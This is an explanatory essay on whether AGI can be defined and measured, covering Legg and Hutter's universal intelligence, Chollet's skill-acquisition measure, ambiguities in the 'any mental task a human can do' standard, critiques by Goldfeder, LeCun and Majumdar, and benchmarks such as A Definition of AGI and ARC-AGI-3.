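There are 2³ = 8 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, from 000 to 111. Suppose a learner sees the values at the first two points and has to guess the third. One learner, the repeater, guesses that the third value will be the same as the second, while another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite. Each is right about four of the eight functions: the repeater about 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the contrarian about 001, 010, 101 and 110.

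Whatever the first two values are, exactly two functions fit them, one with a 0 at the third point and one with a 1. If all eight functions count equally, no rule can predict the third value better on average than a coin toss. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains, assuming equal weights means that the examples a learner has seen provide no evidence about the rest.

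Now suppose that the constant functions, 000 and 111, have 2-bit programs and the other six have 4-bit programs. Legg and Hutter's rule gives each constant function a weight of 1/4 and each of the others a weight of 1/16, for a total of 7/8. The functions that the repeater gets right have a combined weight of 5/8, so it is right about 71 per cent of the time (5/8 divided by 7/8). The contrarian is right about 29 per cent of the time.

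Weighting all strings equally puts most of the weight on disordered ones. A bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that at most about one in a thousand strings of any given length can be produced by a program 11 or more bits shorter than the string. A learner tested equally on all possible strings would therefore be tested almost entirely on noise. Legg and Hutter reply that the no free lunch theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because they never weight environments equally.

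The reply is correct, but it makes the theorem's relevance depend on what the world is like. A preference for simplicity is enough to learn from simple data, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* points out, but it could be useless or harmful elsewhere. If somebody chose a reference machine on which 001 and 110 had the shortest programs, the contrarian would win. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. The success of science is good evidence that the world has regularities simple enough to find, but much weaker evidence that the right weight for an environment is exactly 2 to the power of −*K*. Some arguments against AGI itself also use the theorem, including the one in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable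 Intelligence* by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026).

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, drew a different lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem. He argued that every learner needs built-in assumptions, and that people's assumptions suit the kinds of problems they face. He therefore rejected a single scale for all possible agents and defined a system's intelligence relative to a chosen range of tasks. He recommended choosing tasks that matter to humans.

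Chollet's main complaint was that researchers kept measuring skill. When a person plays chess well, it is reasonable to infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it skill by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Given unlimited data, even a program that stores every situation it has seen and copies the response to the most similar one could master any video game. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far it had to generalise.

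Formally, he separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and attributes intelligence to the system and skill to the program. For example, a training algorithm is a learning system, and the finished network that plays one particular game is a skill program. After training, only the skill program is tested.

Chollet measures the other quantities by program length, as Legg and Hutter did. For example, the shortest program that solves a task well enough might be 100 bits long.

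- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. If someone who had the untrained system would need only 90 more bits to write down the solution, the priors are 0.1.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, also as a share of the 100 bits. Information that the system has already absorbed does not count again, but information that it failed to absorb does.
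- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. If 50 bits are missing, the difficulty is 0.5. If the training program also works in the test, the difficulty is 0.

For example, suppose the training examples label −0.75 "no" and 0.15 "yes". The shortest rule that fits might be "yes if the number is above zero". That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "yes". A longer program that stored both examples and gave each new number the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest rule that fits past examples can work poorly on new ones.

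For each task, the system's contribution is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the possible courses of training and over the tasks, weighting each task by its value. The person doing the measuring chooses those values.

For example, two systems might learn the same game and both reach a skill of 0.9, with priors of 0.1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first learns what it needs in 10 rounds, for an experience of 0.4. The second takes 100 rounds because it needs the same lessons repeatedly, and its experience is 2.4. The first system's score is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.18. Both would suit a customer who only wanted to play this game equally well, but by Chollet's definition the first is five times as intelligent. If it learns other games as efficiently, it will pick up the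 next one much sooner.

A system that needs no training does not get a high score either. If its engineers have built in the complete solution, as Deep Blue's did for chess, it has nothing left to generalise, so the difficulty and the score are both close to 0.

Chollet's quantities also depend on the lengths of the shortest programs on a fixed universal Turing machine, so nobody can compute them exactly, and their values depend on the choice of machine. That choice may matter less than it does for Υ, because Chollet uses the lengths in ratios instead of exponents. He intended the formula as a guide for designing tests and did not claim that it was the one true definition. The same paper introduced one such test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC.

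Some researchers think that Chollet's definition captures only part of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue prompted by Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, instead defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples that a chosen set of judges cannot tell apart from the originals. By this definition, a language model that can no longer learn is still intelligent at whatever it does well. Ng treats the speed of learning as a separate dimension. This disagreement resembles the earlier one about the coding system that forgets everything overnight, and the mathematics doesn't settle it. Legg and Hutter's definition rewards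 good results, including those that come from learning quickly, while Chollet's includes how efficiently a system learns.

### What the formulas leave out

None of these definitions mentions neurons, silicon or any other material, so none depends on what a system is made of. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that links each history of observations, rewards and actions to the next action, and they say that the agent could be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Chollet represents learning systems as programs and strings of bits.

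Υ gives a silicon agent and a living one the same score if they earn the same rewards. This is not evidence that substrate is irrelevant, because it may still be impossible to build a silicon agent that earns those rewards.

The formulas also leave out the resources a system needs to run. Legg and Hutter argue that this is right, since a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information, and has no term for energy or computing time. If a computer needed a power station's worth of electricity to match a brain, its score would be no lower under either formula.

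Legg and Hutter's definition also considers only external behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. They call this approach "unabashedly functional", though it is a looser standard than functionalism in the philosophy of mind. They accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Their measure could still reveal a difference between people and computers if the difference affected performance. They note that if someone proved an upper limit on Υ for all feasible machines, and humans scored above it, this would show that human thought involves something no computer can do, but they knew of no such limit.

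## Whether "any mental task a human can do" is a coherent standard

Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, which does not mention people, the human-task standard, "any mental task a human can do", measures machines against humans. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as using a slightly weaker version, in which AGI is a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Two people can accept the standard and mean very different things by it, because "a human", "mental", "any" and "can do" are all ambiguous.

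### "A human"

Suppose Nora drives a bus, Felix translates Finnish and Ruth is a doctor. The table gives each of them a score out of 10 on four tasks, and anyone who scores at least 5 can do the task. The last three columns show the score a system would need under three readings of "a human", with Nora as the typical person.

| Task | Nora | Felix | Ruth | Everything a typical person can do | Everything some person can do | Everything the best performers can do |
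|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a week's meals on a budget | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Translate a letter from Finnish | 0 | 9 | 0 | No requirement | 5 | 9 |
| Diagnose a rash from a photograph | 1 | 1 | 8 | No requirement | 5 | 8 |
| Play chess at a club | 2 | 5 | 6 | No requirement | 5 | 6 |

A system that could only plan meals would match the typical person on these tasks. To do everything that at least one person can do, it would need to be passable at all four, which none of the three people manages. Felix, for example, can't diagnose a rash, and Ruth can't read Finnish. To match the best performers, the system would have to translate as well as Felix and diagnose as well as Ruth. Among all living people, that would mean matching the best translator, the best doctor and the best chess player at once.

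A standard for machines that no person meets is not contradictory, but "human-level" is a misleading name for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the abilities of a well-educated individual as its standard and excluding a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's skills. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, uses "AGI" for roughly the level of a single median person and "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything.

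### "Mental"

Many tasks are partly mental and partly physical, such as stitching a wound, driving in heavy rain or making an omelette. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that Hassabis's word "cognitive" seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. Leaving these out makes a large difference because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with many things people find easy, like moving around, and do well at things people find hard, like chess. LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, was still saying in December 2025 that robots could not do what any cat can.

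*A Definition of AGI* leaves out movement and touch because it aims to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But a robot can fail to make an omelette either because its arm is too weak to lift the pan, which is a limitation of its body, or because it has a good arm but does not know how hard to grip an egg. In people, the brain controls the grip, so it is hard to see why that skill should not count as mental.

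One possible rule is that a task is mental if a person could do it entirely through a screen and keyboard, which includes translation but excludes cooking. Another is that a task is mental if a person could do it by operating a robot from a distance, as some surgeons do. A clumsy robot would limit the person and the AI system equally, so any difference in their performance would come from how well they controlled it. This second rule would include the coffee test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Both rules are reasonably clear, but a system could easily pass under the first and fail under the second.

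### "Any"

A system fails this standard if a human can do even one mental task that it can't. But no number of successes can fully confirm that a system meets the standard, because people keep inventing new tasks, such as designing smartphone apps, which nobody needed to do in 1990.

This does not make the standard incoherent. "Every bridge built to this design will carry a lorry" has the same form, and engineers find such claims useful even though they can't test every bridge. But the standard needs to specify how reliable the system has to be. A pianist who can play a sonata sometimes hits a wrong note, so one mistake does not show that a system can't do a task.

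The word "any" also means that a system's worst task determines whether it qualifies. AI systems tend to have very uneven abilities, and Genewein and colleagues expect that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Under this standard, read strictly, a system that proved new theorems and ran a profitable company would still fail if it couldn't tell which of two ropes in a photograph was on top.

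### "Can do"

Nora can't translate Finnish now, but she might be able to after three years of study. If abilities she could acquire count, the typical person can do far more than the table suggests, since most people could probably learn most trades to a passable level. But at three years per trade, Nora could learn only about 13 in a 40-year working life. A machine that could learn any trade, but had to forget it before learning the next, would match Nora if the examiner tested one trade at a time, but would fall behind her if it were expected to retain what it had learned.

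The standard also needs a time limit. With enough time and paper, a person could work through any computer program by hand, like the clerk in Turing's analysis. At one minute per chess position, a person would need about 190 years to work through one second of Deep Blue's search. Without a time limit, "any mental task a human can do" includes everything any computer can do, so the comparison with humans no longer limits which tasks count.

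Letting people use outside help causes a similar problem. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so the human level keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore compare AGI with today's individuals. An examiner would still have to decide whether the person may use a calculator, a search engine or an AI system. If the person may consult the system being tested, the system can hardly ever outperform them.

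### Tasks that depend on who does them

Ruth can remember attending her first day at school, but no machine or other person can. If this counts as a mental task, no person or machine could do every mental task that some person can do, however intelligent it was. One could describe the task more generally, as remembering events from one's own past. A machine that kept a record of its earlier work could attempt that, though it would have no childhood to describe.

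Other tasks require a particular legal or social position. Only a patient can give her own consent to an operation, and only a citizen can vote in most national elections. A change in the law could allow a machine to vote without making it any more intelligent.

A simple way to exclude these cases is to count a task only if a judge could mark the result without knowing who produced it. This rule includes translation but excludes remembering one's first day at school, because the judge would have to know whose memory it was supposed to be.

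The same rule applies to tasks that seem to need a living body. It excludes truthfully reporting hunger, which a machine without a stomach can't do, because the correct answer depends on who is speaking. It includes deciding whether a soup needs more salt, because the judge can serve the soup to guests and ask them. Some people may think that a cook has to have eaten to season food well. We can apply the rule without assuming they are wrong, because if they are right, the machine's soup should be worse.

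However, the rule only makes sense for comparing performance. Someone who wants to know whether a machine works the same way a person does may care a great deal about hunger and childhood memories, and would need a different test.

### The objection that humans are not general

Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions based on human abilities for another reason: they don't think human intelligence is general. According to a transcript in the Language Log post *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun had already said in a Paris talk that "AGI" is "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

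In their February 2026 paper, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv consider two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do many different kinds of things, such as planning, abstract thinking and moving around. The other is that humans as a species seem able to specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. The paper argues that both reasons are circular, because both involve judging how general humans are from a list of things that humans do.

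Outside that list, humans look much narrower. Evolution prepared them for tasks that helped them survive in the physical world. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers beat him easily, and writing a program that can do so is no longer especially hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which people do badly at best.

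The paper then proposes three requirements for a definition of AGI: it must be possible to achieve, it must be consistent (a definition that claims to be about generality must require real generality), and progress towards it must be measurable. According to the paper, Legg and Hutter's definition fails the first requirement because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. The well-educated-adult definition fails the second, as do Hassabis's and Chollet's. The OpenAI Charter's definition fails the second because it covers only economically valuable work, and the third because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks.

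Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

Arguing that humans are general because they can do everything humans do is circular, but the human-task standard doesn't need that argument. A general practitioner does not practise every branch of medicine, and the name causes little confusion. A commenter quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence "in all domains where humans are intelligent", which most people would call AGI. Another suggests that a reasonable version of LeCun's complaint would be about terminology, and that the term "human-level AI" would solve it. Goldfeder and colleagues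 reply that words matter when they name a field's goal, and that thinking of humans as general has led researchers to aim at imitating them. That may be a good reason to choose a different goal, but it does not make the human-task standard inconsistent.

Their argument about feasibility is also weaker against this standard than against Legg and Hutter's. They point out that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, and they also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. But humans do only a finite number of tasks at any one time, and the tasks overlap. Learning to read, for example, helps with law, medicine and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but add that training one system on conflicting tasks can make it worse at them. They expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold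 and folds laundry to do worse at each than a specialist would. Even if they are right, a generalist could do worse than the specialist machine at every task and still translate as well as Felix and diagnose as well as Ruth.

Goldfeder and colleagues' third complaint, that nobody can test a system on everything, is correct, but it also applies to their own proposal. Superhuman adaptable intelligence still involves "any task humans can do", so it has the same endless list of tasks and the same uncertainty about which humans to compare with. It also adds useful tasks beyond human ability, and they say they have not defined "utility" precisely. Measuring the speed of learning still requires choosing tasks. If one system learns card games in a minute and surgery in ten years, and another takes a month over each, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts before saying which learns faster.

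### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis and LeCun had already argued about this in public in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence and that people's sense of being general was "simply an illusion", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He too used chess as his example, saying that people are bad at it because they lack the speed and memory to search through enough moves.

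Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but argued that brains are general "in the Turing Machine sense", because a system with the right architecture and enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. He described both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess, since it was remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all.

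Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and that it would not matter much if they were, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

Hassabis's argument shows less than it seems to, because a very simple computer with unlimited memory is also universal, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason alone. Being able to carry out any program is also different from being able to learn it. Someone could follow Deep Blue's instructions by hand for 190 years without working out how to write them. Hassabis's point that people invented chess is better evidence of breadth, because they did it within the limits of real brains.

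However, the "tiny fraction" argument proves very little about humans in particular. Almost all possible functions are as disordered as a record of coin tosses, and a person or computer can learn such a function only by memorising it. Every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of possible functions, so this limit can't make humans specialised. The chess example is more convincing, because chess has a structure that machines can exploit better than people.

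The two sides are therefore mostly talking about different things. Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without practical limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it does under those limits. Neither position undermines the human-task standard, which only requires a machine to do what people actually do.

### Whether "human-level" is a mathematical property

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" does not name a mathematical property. People differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine scores on them. Majumdar adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, and concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

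Majumdar makes this argument informally, without a proof. The first half shows that "human-level" is incomplete, which is easy to fix by being more specific. "Human height" likewise becomes a number once it is specified as "the median height of adult women in Norway in 2026." The second half is close to Goldfeder and colleagues' objection, and the human-task standard can survive it for the same reason.

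The formal part of the paper defines AGI relative to four things: a set of tasks, how often each task comes up (the task mix), a way of scoring, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. A system has to satisfy nine conditions. The first is breadth, which requires that for a task drawn at random from the mix:

P(score ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *θ* is the pass mark and *δ* is the share of failures allowed. If *δ* is 0.05, the system has to pass at least 95 per cent of the time.

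Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one task mix and not under another. The proof uses mixes that contain only one task. Felix would pass if every task were a Finnish letter and fail if every task were a rash. The theorem is true, but nobody would test generality with a single task, and the theorem doesn't show that the verdict would change between two broad, sensible mixes.

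Another theorem is about fragility. Majumdar writes that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof needs a change larger than *δ*. Suppose a system has to pass 95 per cent of tasks and currently passes all of them. If a task it always fails becomes 1 per cent of the mix, the system still passes 99 per cent. It stops being AGI only if the new task makes up more than 5 per cent. Very small changes matter only for a system already close to the limit. A related theorem about robustness works only if the definition allows no failures.

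Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest possible average score across all task mixes equals its score on its worst task. From this the paper concludes that AGI can't be independent of the task mix. But "any mental task" requires a system to pass every task, and a system that does so will pass under every mix. Majumdar accepts that this requirement is formally well defined, but sets it aside because for a rich enough set of tasks it would be either impossible or empty, and because adding one very hard task could change whether a system qualifies. Human tasks are a more limited set, and by definition at least one person can do each of them.

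Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, a result related to the halting problem, to argue that no program can correctly decide for every possible system whether it is AGI. Even if that is right, an examiner could test a particular system and report a margin of error. Rice's theorem also concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited resources. If those limits include running time and the list of tasks is finite, an examiner can run the system on every task.

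The paper therefore gives good support to the modest conclusion that a claim about AGI needs to specify the tasks, the scoring and the resources. It doesn't show that the human-task standard is meaningless once someone has specified them.

### Repairing the definition

The simplest fix is to say which humans the system is compared with. Aguilera Briones lists the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in a field and the whole human population, and notes that each gives a different threshold. Naming a year also helps, so that the threshold does not rise when people get better tools.

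Percentiles specify how well the system has to do, but they can be misleading. In the table above, the median score for translating Finnish is 0, so a system could match the median without knowing a word of the language. *Levels of AGI* avoids this by comparing systems with skilled people, but a system at the median in every skill would then be a competent doctor, translator and engineer, which no person is. Even when the comparison is with everyone, few people reach the median in everything. If 20 skills were unrelated, only about one person in a million would be at or above the median in all of them, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. People who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, so the true number would be higher, but a person who reached the median on every task would still be unusual.

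Another option is to test a random sample of tasks. If a system passes 300 tasks in a row, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than 1 in 100, because a system that failed 1 in 100 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result applies only to the list the sample came from, so it matters who writes the list. Aguilera Briones warns that the people who claim to have built an AGI often choose the tasks, and recommends fixing the range of tasks before anyone sees the results.

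Replacing "any" with "most" means that one odd failure no longer disqualifies a system, but the result then depends on how tasks are counted. Translation could be one task or thousands, one for each pair of languages. If it is thousands, a system that was good at languages and bad at everything else would do "most" tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) counts broad domains of ability, and treats "the majority" of human cognitive domains and "all" of them as separate levels. A proposal described in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) measures the spread of tasks a system can solve separately from their difficulty, so that exceptional ability in one area isn't mistaken for breadth.

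Requiring the ability to learn is the best way to deal with tasks nobody has thought of yet. This requirement needs limits on time and teaching. Otherwise, the makers of a system that had failed to learn bookkeeping could always say it needed more time.

These repairs work better together than separately. For example, one could call a system an AGI if it does at least as well as the median adult of 2026 on at least 95 per cent of tasks drawn at random from a published list of office work and everyday problems, when both have the same week of instruction, tools and deadline. People could agree on whether a system met this definition, even if they objected to almost every detail of it.

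### Which readings work

"Any mental task a human can do" could mean everything a typical person can do, everything some person can do, or everything the best performers can do. Each version is coherent if it comes with a list of tasks, a level of reliability, and limits on time and help. A machine that fails either of the last two might still have human-like intelligence, because every human fails them too.

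The original wording, without these details, is vague but usable in clear cases. Deep Blue fails under every reading, because it could only play chess. A system that passed large random samples of every kind of mental work, and learned new kinds as fast as people do, would meet the standard on most readings. The wording doesn't settle the case of a system that does most office jobs well but fails at a few things any ten-year-old can do, because the answer depends on what "any" means. Hassabis's "pretty much any" allows some failures but doesn't specify how many.

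The standard "any mental task a human can do" fails on three readings. If the tasks include remembering a particular person's first day at school, only that person can meet it. If people have unlimited time and paper, the standard covers everything computable and has nothing to do with human ability. And if "any" means every task that people will ever invent, with no failures allowed, a test can show that a system falls short but not that AGI has arrived.

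## Tests that compare machines with people

No test can cover every mental task that people do, so examiners choose a sample and infer from it how a system would do on the rest. Examiners can learn a lot about a person from a small sample because human mental abilities tend to be correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, will probably also be better than average at arithmetic and at retelling a story. Psychologists have more than a century of data on these correlations. AI researchers have borrowed many of the tests used on people, but a machine's abilities may not be correlated in the same way.

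### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* measures machines against a well-educated adult, using a score based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped almost all major intelligence tests since about 2000. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits, at the bottom.

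The framework uses ten broad abilities and gives each of them 10 per cent of the total.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
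| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
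| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers partly make up for this by giving a model a very long input, such as all the code for a project, every time it starts work. *A Definition of AGI* calls this a "capability contortion", because it uses a strong ability to cover for a missing one. This workaround is expensive, and it fails on work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

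The framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may reach different totals. Full marks require mastery of all ten abilities, a higher standard than having a degree, so many graduates would presumably score less than 100 per cent, though it is unclear how much less. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

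The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 per cent is the score of a model from 2025 and does not measure how much its successors have improved.

### How an average hides a zero

GPT-5's total is an ordinary average, so its full marks in mathematics help to make up for its zero in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area and that the average should penalise gaps. He uses the generalised mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is:

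*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* determines how much a high score can compensate for a low one. Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the square root of 90 × 10, or 30. With *p* = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, 18. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 10.

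The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with 10⁻⁶, and reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. (He starts from an ordinary average of 58 per cent instead of 57.) But the result depends heavily on which number replaces the zero. With the scores in the table, the geometric mean is about 15 per cent if we replace the zero with a millionth of full marks, 39 per cent with a hundredth, and 4 per cent with a trillionth.

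Fourati prefers to average *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24 per cent and GPT-4 7 per cent. He points out that 24 per cent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which versions of the model scored between about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because the puzzles don't test whether a system remembers anything from the day before, and GPT-5's weakness in that ability is what lowers its score. Two percentages on different scales can also be close by coincidence.

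The stricter means also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 gets 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning, but one component of that score is a zero for adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the components, the score falls from 70 to 19. Each further division adds another chance of a zero, and almost any person would score zero on something in a long enough list, which would make their geometric mean zero.

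However, Fourati is right that the ordinary average can mislead. If GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage rose from 0 to 30 per cent, its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. The change in the geometric mean may be a better guide to how much more useful the system would be as an office assistant, which has to remember last week's decisions, but the change in the ordinary average might be better for a translator that handles one letter at a time. *A Definition of AGI* itself warns that a system with a score of 90 per cent and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores with the total.

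### Profiles and human baselines

Burnell and colleagues also divide intelligence into ten parts, but don't calculate a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

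One proposal is to test a system on many tasks for each mental faculty, such as reasoning or learning. The tasks should be secret, so that developers cannot train the system on the answers, and outsiders should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. For example, a system might do better than 95 per cent of people at reasoning but only 10 per cent at learning, and its profile would show both figures.

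A system that scores below the human median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues say that even a system at the 99th percentile on all of them would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people covers the full range of human ability.

The choice of categories affects a system's score. Speed, for example, makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, so faster chips could raise a system's total even if it gave exactly the same answers. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

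A system tested with its built-in tools can look up a historical date instead of recalling it, in which case the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the human participants the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but the task then tests people's ability to search as well.

The three profiles in the March 2026 paper describe imaginary systems, because good tests did not yet exist for several faculties. Google DeepMind therefore ran a competition with the data-science site Kaggle to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly announced prizes totaling $200,000. One winner in the executive-functions track, zxsimon, describes entering two tests with a partner, one of metacognition and one of executive functions, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind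 hackathon)*. The competition asked for candidate tests, which someone would still have to give to a representative sample of people before using them to produce the profiles the paper describes.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question, which makes any score less certain. A model that answers a question correctly 95 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of getting it right ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A person who knows how many days there are in a week answers that question correctly more than 95 per cent of the time.

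In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of this kind of reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It has 544 prompts and checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a three-week contest offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find further tasks that leading models get wrong. Those tasks should help developers find weaknesses, but they can't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because contestants will have picked them for being hard for models.

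### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule, such as filling each enclosed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Knowing many facts helps little, because each puzzle has its own rule.

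The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a human study in which every task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least one person with no prior training, though a typical person may have failed many of them. In the foundation's 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best solved 24 per cent of the private tasks at a computing cost of $0.20 per task.

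The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games that resemble video games, and ARC Prize says that players have to explore, plan and sometimes work out what the goal is. In a personal blog post, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz says there are 135 games. Some are public and others are hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

People can solve all of the games, but at first AI systems could solve almost none. The best score at launch was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). For two newer models, ddxgz gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The foundation's results page *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model 30.16 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per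 cent in another, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The two set-ups used different harnesses, meaning the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages which parts of its earlier work remain available to it. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing a long history of play. Since the foundation published both results on the same day, the 37-point difference came from the harness. The lower figure is fairer to compare with other companies' models, but a customer who can use OpenAI's features may care more about the higher one.

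OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, meaning that there was little room left to improve. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. That caution makes sense because the games don't require a system to follow a conversation, recognise a voice or remember a colleague's preferences from last month. A system could get a perfect score on them and still score zero for long-term memory storage.

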